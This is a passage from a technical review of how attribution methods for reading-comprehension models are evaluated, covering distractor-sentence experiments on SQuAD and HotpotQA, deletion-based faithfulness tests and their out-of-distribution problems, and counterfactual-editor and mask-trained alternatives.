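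These are not RC tasks, and the second model had to predict answers to unedited inputs, so the results do not directly test Ye and colleagues' claim. They are still evidence against any general advantage for pairs, because the better format depended on both the dataset and the calculation. Sun and colleagues also tested links between whole phrases. By their count, these links helped the second model most in 9 of 12 cases, a result that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats. Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to the extra context in a phrase, which single tokens lack even in pairs.

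## Distractor sentences in HotpotQA and SQuAD

For the yes/no questions, Ye and colleagues rewrote facts in the passage. In their other two experiments, they kept the original text and added a distractor sentence, which suggests a wrong answer without changing the right one. A model that uses the whole question should ignore the distractor. Ye and colleagues wanted to use attribution scores on the original passage to predict which questions the model would get wrong after they added a distractor.

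### Sentences that fool SQuAD models

The idea comes from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They suspected that SQuAD models mostly matched words. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a distractor sentence in four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
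2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

This leaves up to five versions, and AddSent uses whichever one lowers the model's F1 most. Adding these sentences to the end of the passage cut the average F1 of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because people make occasional mistakes and the attack keeps the worst of several attempts. People scored 89.2 when one version was picked at random. Jia and Liang call the models' fault overstability, meaning that a model treats two sentences as equivalent even though a changed word makes their meanings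 different.

Training can remove most of this weakness. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) included attacked passages in the training data for ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter model. The model answered 89.89 per cent of AddSent questions exactly right, against 90.73 per cent on ordinary SQuAD. By comparison, the RoBERTa model that Ye and colleagues attacked was trained only on ordinary SQuAD, and its F1 was 92.2 there and 68.0 on the attacked version. The ELECTRA model may, however, have learned to recognise AddSent's sentences rather than to read questions more carefully.

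### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

HotpotQA's bridge questions are meant to require two steps linked by an intermediate entity, but three papers from 2019 showed that one step is often enough.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others, so it could not combine facts from two sentences. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 per cent for a random choice. One question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer, Delhi, contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it without identifying which company the family owns.

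In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT model that read each HotpotQA paragraph separately. It reached an F1 of 67.08, while the best systems on the public leaderboard scored just under 70. They also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed two reasoning steps. In 35 others, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak to mislead a reader, often because only one paragraph mentioned the type of thing the question asked for. Hiding one of the two relevant paragraphs lowered people's F1 on 200 bridge questions only from 87.37 to 82.06.

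These results show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given all the paragraphs uses it. Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested this in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*. They found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, replaced the answer and the title, and added the copy to the input. The copy fits the last step of the question but has no connection to the first. Their baseline model's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67 per cent, and in 96.3 per cent of the new errors the model's answer included text from an added paragraph.

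Several of these papers discuss a question about which government post the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held. Jiang and Bansal recommended it as a pattern for future datasets, because "what government position" gives a model few words to match. Min and colleagues listed it as answerable in one step, because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post. Both judgements can be right, since a model with only one candidate doesn't need to match words. When Ye and colleagues tried the question, layer-wise attention attribution gave its highest score to the link between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador" in the passage. When they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's years as secretary of state, the model's answer changed to "United States secretary".

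### Fifty bridge questions

Ye and colleagues repeated this with 50 randomly chosen bridge questions. They split each question into a *primary* part, which contains the question word and the main clause, and a *secondary* part, which identifies the intermediate entity. For example, the primary part of one question is "What is the name of the fight song of the university", and the secondary part specifies that the university's main campus is in Lawrence, Kansas, and that it has branches around Kansas City. The right answer is "Kansas Song".

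Two of the researchers each wrote one distractor per question, a sentence that answered the primary part of the question but not the secondary part. For the question about the fight song, one distractor was "Texas Fight is a fight song of the University of Texas at Austin." Such a sentence could easily turn up in a search result, so the edited input is a realistic counterfactual. The distractors changed the model's answer to 28 of the 50 questions.

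To predict these changes, the researchers measured how much of the question's importance belonged to the primary part:

f = (total score of the primary part) / (total score of the whole question)

For a pairwise method, each total includes every link that touches the words being scored. If the primary part of the fight song question scored 0.6 and the secondary part 0.2, f would be 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A high f suggests that the model largely ignores which university the question is about, so if f is above the threshold, the prediction is that a distractor will change the answer.

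| Method | Scores | Simulation accuracy (%) | Correct out of 50 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 78.0 | 39 | 81.7 |
| SHAP | Tokens | 76.0 | 38 | 75.0 |
| LIME | Tokens | 74.0 | 37 | 71.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | Tokens | 72.0 | 36 | 77.9 |
| Attention attribution, layers scaled together | Pairs | 72.0 | 36 | 79.1 |
| DiffMask | Tokens | 68.0 | 34 | 62.3 |
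| Archipelago | Pairs | 62.0 | 31 | 57.5 |
| Model confidence | None | 66.0 | 33 | 65.9 |
| More common label | None | 56.0 | 28 | – |

Layer-wise attention attribution came first again, but it beat SHAP by only one question. Its lead over SHAP, Integrated Gradients and jointly scaled attention attribution is not significant in the researchers' bootstrap test. Fifty questions are too few to rank the top five methods, but all five probably do better than chance, since random scores at their best threshold would average about 60 per cent here and reach 72 per cent only once in about 95 tries.

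Dividing the primary part's score by the whole question's score makes a single threshold easier to justify for layer-wise scores, because the share does not depend on their varying totals. But if some scores are negative, the share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a primary part of 0.4 and a secondary part of −0.3 give a share of 4. A long primary part will also tend to have a large share because it has more words. The study has no baseline that uses only the length of the two parts, so some of the accuracy in the table could come from length.

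A further problem for pairwise methods is that the formula counts links between the two parts of the question towards the primary part, even though a strong link is a sign that the model used the secondary part. Suppose the link between "university" and "Lawrence" scores 0.3, the links from the primary part to the passage total 0.5, and those from the secondary part to the passage total 0.2. Then f is 0.8, but it would be 0.5 if the first link counted towards the secondary part.

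The labels are also imperfect because they depend on the quality of the two distractors. One question asks for a screenwriter with credits for *Evolution*, and one of its distractors says that Damien Chazelle wrote *La La Land*, which does not answer even the primary part. A model unaffected by this sentence might still be taking the shortcut. Another question asks about an award won by the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel, but the printed passage names the wrong man as his father, so a model that followed both steps literally would not reach the expected answer. The experiment also lacks a control with an irrelevant added sentence, which would show how often any insertion changes the answer.

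### The SQuAD attacks

The SQuAD experiment reuses Jia and Liang's distractors. It keeps only questions with at least four valid distractors, which leaves 276 originals and 1,506 inputs in all. The larger sample makes this the most precise of the three experiments, though the distractors offer limited variety because those for one question usually reword the same false statement. The model counts as resistant if it keeps its answer under every attack.

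Here f is the total score of the question's keywords, which are the proper nouns and numbers that a part-of-speech tagger identifies. For a question about which Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50, the keywords are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A high total predicts that the model will resist the distractor, because a distractor that doesn't answer the question must differ from it in at least one of these details.

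| Method | Scores | Simulation accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Attention attribution, layers scaled together | Pairs | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| LIME | Tokens | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | Tokens | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Tokens | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| Archipelago | Pairs | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| DiffMask | Tokens | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Model confidence | None | 58.3 | 57.8 |
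| More common label | None | 52.1 | – |

On SQuAD, scaling one layer at a time raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, or about two questions, and slightly lowered AUC. The gain in accuracy was 18 points on yes/no questions and 6 on bridge questions. One possible reason for the smaller gain on SQuAD is that an answer there usually needs only one match between the question and a sentence, which may leave fewer long chains of links for joint scaling to undervalue. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

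Both versions of attention attribution did better than the token methods, and the layer-wise version's lead over LIME and SHAP in AUC is statistically significant. These results are better evidence for pairwise scores than those on the bridge questions, although Archipelago, which is also pairwise, performed close to the model's confidence. Among the four token methods, Integrated Gradients had the highest AUC on both kinds of HotpotQA question but fell well behind LIME and SHAP on SQuAD.

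No method did very well, perhaps partly because of the keyword rule. AddSent changes names, adjectives and common nouns, but f leaves out the adjectives and common nouns. In the question about ABC, a model could reject the distractor because of "domestic", and this would not affect f. Adding up the scores also hides whether the model neglected any keywords. A model that relied entirely on "Florida" could have the same total as one that used all three keywords equally, but only the first would be likely to be misled by a sentence about a Florida stadium and a different Super Bowl.

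Individual cases can still be informative. For a question about a typeface used by ABC, layer-wise attention attribution put weight on "what typeface" but very little on "ABC", and a distractor did change the model's answer.

### Changing the order of the paragraphs

Shuffling the paragraphs of a HotpotQA passage keeps every fact, but it changed the model's answer too often. Ye and colleagues do not report how often, but they suspect the model learned to associate answers with certain positions. None of their attribution methods could show this.

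Models can learn to rely on the position of an answer in the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on a version of SQuAD with a skewed distribution of answer positions. Its performance was 37.48 per cent, and rose to 81.64 per cent when they corrected for the skew during training.

The scores miss the effect of shuffling for two reasons. First, the test predicts a change by adding up the scores of certain words, such as the ones an edit replaces, but shuffling replaces no words. Second, the methods hold position fixed. When LIME or SHAP masks a word, the mask stays in the word's place. With Integrated Gradients, a baseline of mask tokens has the same positions as the input, so position gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it. Attention weights may partly reflect position, but the score of a link does not show how much.

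*Revisiting LRP* offers a possible remedy for relevance propagation by treating each input as a pair of token and position, so that relevance can flow to either one. A natural test would be whether high position relevance on the original passage predicts which answers change after shuffling.

Large recent models depend less on order, at least on average. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. On English questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, whose gap reached 9.8 in Spanish. Accuracy was measured over 500 questions, so individual answers can change without affecting it. If moving the document corrects 20 answers and makes 20 others wrong, accuracy stays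 the same, but an attribution method would have 40 changes to predict. Order may also matter more when a question needs two documents. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that performance on two-step questions in several languages fell when the documents came in reverse order.

### Using the scores to catch mistakes

The 2021 experiments used hand-written rules to turn attribution scores into predictions. In their calibration study, Ye and Durrett instead trained a random forest on 500 examples to learn rules for predicting whether an answer was right. They grouped words by part of speech and by whether they were in the question or the passage, then added up the LIME or SHAP scores in each group. For example, one total might cover all the proper nouns in the question. The random forest used these totals and simpler features, such as passage length and the reading comprehension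 model's confidence.

The model was trained on SQuAD. The table gives results on SQuAD with AddSent distractors and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with web text. "Surest quarter" is the model's F1 when it answers only the 25 per cent of questions on which the classifier is most confident.

| Information used | AddSent, accuracy (%) | AddSent, surest quarter (F1) | TriviaQA, accuracy (%) | TriviaQA, surest quarter (F1) |
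|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence only | 62.6 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 82.1 |
| All features except attribution | 63.6 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| With SHAP | 69.3 | 91.2 | 71.8 | 84.7 |
| With LIME | 70.3 | 92.3 | 72.0 | 85.4 |

Adding LIME scores to the other features raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the attacked questions. On the quarter of these questions with the highest confidence, the model did about as well as on ordinary SQuAD. The gain was only 0.8 points on TriviaQA and similarly small on HotpotQA. Ye and Durrett suggest that SHAP trails LIME because of the weight it gives to nearly blank inputs.

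The large gain on AddSent is probably specific to that attack. The classifier was given attributions for passages that contained the distractor, so it could learn to recognize a successful attack, whereas the 2021 test used only the original passage. A LIME-based classifier trained on AddSent did not transfer to HotpotQA, where it scored 71.4 on a measure that averages F1 over every possible cut-off, below the 75.7 obtained using the model's own confidence. One trained on TriviaQA did transfer to HotpotQA, scoring 77.0.

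Training the model itself is better if its parameters are available. Training on the same 500 examples raised the RoBERTa model's F1 on AddSent from 68.0 to 84.3, while a classifier can only hold back doubtful answers. The classifier is therefore most useful for models that outsiders can query but not change, and even then each explanation requires many queries.

Later studies extended this approach. *CATfOOD* (2023) added explanations based on attention and gradients, along with information about the meaning of the highest-scoring words. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) used attribution scores to predict which of several models would do best on unfamiliar data. The scores helped, but simply measuring accuracy on a handful of examples from that data was a surprisingly strong alternative.

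Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, studied explanations that the language model InstructGPT wrote before answering, instead of attributions. They used questions with Jiang and Bansal's added paragraphs because InstructGPT already did well on the ordinary HotpotQA paragraphs. They checked the explanations against the passages. Treating answers with accurate explanations as right and the others as wrong was correct in 80.0 per cent of cases, compared with 62.0 per cent for treating every answer as right.

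### Distractors for newer models

Language models have become better at ignoring sentences that only share words with the question, so researchers have written more elaborate distractors. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) used a question from Ye and colleagues' set about the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. A 2021 distractor for this question gave the capacity of an arena in Munich and did not mention the team. Bhuiya and colleagues instead added two paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. The first says that the Maineiacs held their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second says that this arena seats 4,500.

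Distractors of this kind lowered the F1 of the tested language models, including GPT-4, by up to 45 per cent of its original value. People in a user study had no difficulty with these distractors. The researchers also inspected the examples built on ordinary words, such as "home" and "playoff", and discarded 13 of 132 because the added text contradicted the original.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combined false chains with invented facts, so that a model could not answer from memory. The false chains lowered the share of exactly right answers from 24.77 to 19.30 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.86 to 47.74 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although another table in the paper gives Gemini's final score as 44.27. Replacing the real facts with invented ones had already lowered the scores by more, 10.19 points for Qwen and 8.22 for Gemini. Memory could therefore affect behaviour labels too,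 because a model that has memorised the answer may still give it when a distractor is present, even if it has not read the question properly.

False chains would also require a different rule for turning attribution scores into predictions. The primary part's share of the attribution works for the Munich arena, because a model that gives weight to the team's name can use it to reject that arena. But the Maple Leaf Arena also fits the team's name, and only the word "home" in the question rules it out. A model could ignore that word and still appear safe by the 2021 measure if it gave most of its weight to the secondary part.

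## Deleting words compared with rewriting them

Ye and colleagues wrote their HotpotQA edits by hand, which limited each of those experiments to 50 questions. Most tests of attribution instead use a program to delete or blank out the highest-scoring words. These tests can cover thousands of examples, but they often rank explanations differently, and the edited text can be unlike anything the model was trained on.

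### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most common removal tests. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Two of them are RC tasks: BoolQ, and MultiRC, where a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true. Let f(x) be the probability of the model's original answer on the full text x, and let R be the highlighted words:

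comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted, and low sufficiency is good because those words are enough on their own to keep its confidence up. When a method gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues test the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

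The two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Take an invented question, "Is the museum in Leeds?", and a passage that names the city twice. Explanation A highlights "Leeds" in the question, and explanation B highlights the first "Leeds" in the passage. Suppose the model behaves as follows:

| Text the model receives | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9 |
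| Everything except "Leeds" in the question | 0.5 |
| Everything except the first "Leeds" in the passage | 0.8 |
| Only "Leeds" from the question | 0.2 |
| Only the first "Leeds" from the passage | 0.5 |

A does better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. B scores only 0.1 because the passage still names the city once after B's words are deleted. B does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.4 against A's 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The rankings can differ because comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when the selected words are deleted, while sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words are kept.

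The same conflict appears in DeYoung and colleagues' results for both RC datasets:

| Source of the scores | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.028 | −0.154 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random order | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

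Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The BoolQ figures are weak evidence because the model performed poorly (an F1 of 0.471) and a random order of words had better sufficiency than either gradients or attention. LIME scored best on both tests, but its sufficiency was negative, which is odd because it means the model was more confident with a few scattered words than with the whole text. Similarly, DrQA was more confident in its answer about Tesla when the question was just "did".

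### Infidelity, and tests that favour their own kind

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test that uses the scores themselves and not only their order. It changes the input by some amount I, predicts the effect from the scores φ, and compares the prediction with what the model does:

infidelity = average of [ Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

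A lower result is better. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when blank, Iᵢ is 1 for each word the test blanks, and the sum is the total attribution score of those words. The user chooses which words to blank, and that choice can determine which method does best. For example, for the product F = x₁·x₂, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each word 0.5, while occlusion, which blanks one word at a time, gives each word 1.

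| Scores for the two words | Infidelity when the test blanks one word | Infidelity when it blanks both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

Blanking either word lowers F by 1, as occlusion predicts. Blanking both words also lowers F by 1, but their occlusion scores add up to 2.

Yeh and colleagues proved that occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity if the test blanks single features, Shapley values do if the test draws its masks with SHAP's weights, and the plain gradient does if the changes to the input are tiny. They present these results as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. The results also mean that the choice of changes can determine which method scores best in a comparison.

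*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared three attribution methods on a BERT sentiment model and found that each did best on a test that changed the text in a similar way to the method itself. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives suggested by BERT, and HEDGE scores a phrase by padding out the rest of the sentence. When the test deleted the words ranked most important, leave-one-out did best, with an average loss of confidence of 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. When the test replaced those words with BERT's suggestions, Marg did best with 0.391. HEDGE came last in both tests but did best in a third, which padded out the unimportant words.

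Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how closely other methods resemble it, and nobody should use it to rank them. That goes a little too far, because a deletion test does show how the model reacts to deletions, which is sometimes what a user wants to know. But LIME resembles a deletion test in that it learns its scores from texts with missing words, which is a good reason to discount its lead in the ERASER results. Such resemblance may also explain some of the conflicting evidence that Sarpong and Commey mention, in which studies using the same benchmarks disagreed about which method was most faithful.

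### What a broken text can show

A more basic objection is that deletion produces out-of-distribution inputs. A model trained on complete passages was never trained to answer from one with every fifth word missing. If its answer changes, the cause may be the loss of important words or the damage to the text itself.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the clearest form of this objection to 2019 work by Sara Hooker and colleagues, but they think the objection is too weak. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused it. Asking what the model would have done if such texts had been familiar means asking about a model with different training.

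Hase and colleagues argue that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike its training data, however, a model's output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as its random initial parameters. In their example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then explains each judgement by swapping the word for a mask token. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask, which never appeared in the training data, so one of the two outputs comes from something other than learning. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people assume.

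To make the model familiar with incomplete texts, they add to each training batch a shortened copy of every example, which keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. The correct answer stays the same. Because 5 per cent of a passage is not always enough to answer correctly, the model has to learn how likely each answer is given the remaining words. If its confidence later falls when words are deleted, the fall is easier to interpret as a loss of evidence. Feng and colleagues had trained their model to be *unsure* about shortened questions, so a deletion test on that model would measure the effect of this training instead.

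This training lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered many of the test scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ and from 39.8 to 28.6 on MultiRC. The order of methods could change too. Random search, one of the comparison methods, tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best test score. On BoolQ it scored higher than LIME on the ordinary model (55.8 to 52.0) and lower on the retrained one (31.6 to 36.3), though the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Hase and colleagues read the lower scores as a sign that part of the original scores came from the model's reaction to strange inputs, and warn against preferring ordinary models because those models look easier to explain.

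In their reading comprehension experiments, they never removed words from the questions in BoolQ and MultiRC, reasoning that the question determines how the model should process the passage. That was sensible, but it limits their results to passage words, and much of what Ye and colleagues wanted to learn concerned the question.

A possibly easier alternative to retraining is to fill the gaps with plausible words. When Hase and colleagues did this with words suggested by a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best kind of blank. They took low accuracy as a sign that the input was out-of-distribution, but accuracy can also fall because a plausible word adds new evidence. If "dull" replaces "brilliant" in a review, the review still reads naturally, but a good sentiment model should change its answer. Low accuracy therefore does not show that the rewritten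 texts were further out-of-distribution than the blanked ones.

### An editor that rewrites the highlighted words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) turned this kind of rewriting into a test in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They used a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps with words that should change the first model's answer.

To train an editor, they masked between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens in ordinary examples and taught it to restore the text when given the correct label. The test then runs as follows:

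1. The model under study, the predictor, labels a text, for example as a positive review.
2. An attribution method scores the tokens by how much they favour that label over the runner-up.
3. The program masks the top 10 per cent, and the editor fills the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
4. If the predictor keeps its answer, the program masks 20 per cent, and so on up to 50.

An attribution method is better if the editor can change the answer with fewer masked tokens. The predictors were two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was trained to follow instructions in general and used without further fine-tuning.

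To check whether the rewritten texts were natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable each one was under the predictor. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of the originals, so about 1 per cent of unedited texts would also be counted. The table gives the range across six attribution methods on SST-2, a set of short film reviews.

| What replaces the highlighted tokens | Out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned model (%) | Out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model (%) |
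|---|---|---|
| Editor with 1.4 billion parameters | 0.7–1.7 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Editor with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.8–2.6 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Editor with 6 billion parameters | 5.2–10.9 | 0.4–2.4 |
| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 19.9–83.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Text intact, but the model cannot attend to the tokens | 62.6–80.9 | 0.0–0.1 |
| A mask token | 93.3–99.5 | 0.0–0.5 |
| A token for unknown words | 97.3–100.0 | 0.6–3.4 |

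For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every text with "unknown" tokens was abnormal, while texts from the smallest editor were about as normal as the originals. This is strong evidence against using "unknown" tokens to test such models.

The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them to mean that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text, but they also cite work showing that fine-tuning erases some of a model's general knowledge of language. A model that has lost this knowledge may no longer detect damage to a text, and its answers to damaged texts could still be arbitrary.

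The next table gives the average share of tokens the program had to mask when the smallest editor rewrote the texts. Each figure covers 200 texts, and a failure to change the answer counts as 50 per cent. IMDB contains longer film reviews, and AG-News contains news items on four topics.

| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG-News |
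|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Erasing one token | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

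On the fine-tuned model, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (the sampled version of SHAP) did about as well as random choice. The size of the gradient did far better on sentiment, letting the editor change 67.5 per cent of the answers on SST-2, against 22.5 per cent for random choice. On the instruction-tuned model, all the methods performed closer to random choice, and on AG-News random choice needed the least masking.

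The two better-known methods may have failed partly because of how the researchers ran them. They gave Integrated Gradients five steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed at least 20. To compare the chosen label with the runner-up, they used the plain difference between the two labels for the other methods, but for these two they first rescaled each label's scores to the same overall length, which can reverse the order of the words. Suppose two words score 4 and 3 for the chosen label and 0.4 and 0 for the runner-up. The plain differences are 3.6 and 3, so the first word leads. After rescaling, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 for the chosen label and 1 and 0 for the runner-up, and the differences are −0.2 and 0.6.

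Ju and colleagues' point about resemblance also applies here, because gradients and this test both measure how strongly the output responds to changes in words. An editor can also reverse a review's meaning by writing "not" into a gap, without changing the words the model had relied on. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings of attribution methods mostly agreed across the three editors but not across the various kinds of blank, which favours the test. Some agreement is unsurprising, though, because the editors had the same kind of training.

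All three datasets involve sentiment or topic classification, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh name question answering as future work. The finding about "unknown" tokens probably applies there too, since a damaged passage is unlikely to be closer to normal input for an instruction-tuned model than a damaged review, but the ranking of methods may not. An editor could change most extractive answers by overwriting the answer in the passage, so a method that highlighted only the answer, such as "Stanford University", would score very well without revealing how the model found it. Rewriting the question is also a problem, because a new question often should get a new answer. A reading comprehension version of the test would have to prevent the editor from changing the answer and the question, or target particular facts, as the hand-made edits did.

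### Choosing the test to suit the use

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, accept that the tests will keep disagreeing. They built a model with four features and compared three explanations of one output. A different explanation scored best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict does not depend on the model behaving strangely.

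One paper argues that a requirement for explanations to be accurate is incomplete until it specifies what an explanation means. A highlight could mean that the answer depends on the marked words, or that those words are enough to produce it. The paper describes eight existing tests by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. No experiment can show which choices are correct in general, so whoever runs a test has to justify them by what the test is for.

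Their case study is the notice an American lender must send giving its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved customer. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this customer should be one who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show where the applicant fell short.

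Interactions between factors are harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which consideration should take priority.

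Applied to RC, this approach would separate uses that researchers tend to merge. A user who wants a short excerpt to check an answer against has reason to ask for good sufficiency, but finding out whether the answer would change if the passage were corrected requires a test that rewrites the fact. The approach does not answer the out-of-distribution objection. Even a user with good reason to ask which words the answer depends on can get a misleading result if the model was not trained on passages with blanks.

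### Training models to expect blanks

The other reply is to change the model so that deletion becomes a fair test. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the kind of training that Hase and colleagues had used. They masked half of the examples in each training batch, each at a random rate between 0 and 100 per cent, and left the other half unchanged. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on average across 16 datasets, including BoolQ, although training sometimes took about twice as long.

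They also checked that training with masks had made blanks a normal input for the model. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always predicts the most common label, which is a reason to distrust the low figures for fine-tuned Gemma above. Models trained with masks did about as well as that rule. A statistical test of the models' internal activations gave similar results, with masked text consistently producing normal activations only in models trained on it.

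Madsen and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest attribution scores in stages, recomputed the scores after each stage, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. On their scale, random choice scores 0. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored 171 and Integrated Gradients 106 when both methods distinguished words that supported the answer from words that counted against it. Both scored 136 on bAbI-2, an artificial question answering dataset. So Integrated Gradients can do much better than random choice, at least on other models and with another test.

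Masking-based methods were the most faithful overall. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which lets such methods work as intended. The result could equally come from the resemblance between method and test that Ju and colleagues describe, since both mask words. Comparing the same methods on ordinary models would not show which explanation is right, because the test is invalid for those models.

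This work covered models that fill in masks, and generative models needed a different approach. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, moved the masking into pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to write by restoring randomly masked tokens, so its training includes masks throughout. A token's attribution score is how much the output falls when the token is masked. In the paper, the scores of a faithful attribution must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must be of a kind that training covered. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

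The second requirement directly addresses the out-of-distribution objection. The first requirement is easy to meet for single tokens, because the score is the measured effect. It is not easy to meet for several tokens at once, as the occlusion scores for F = x₁·x₂ show.

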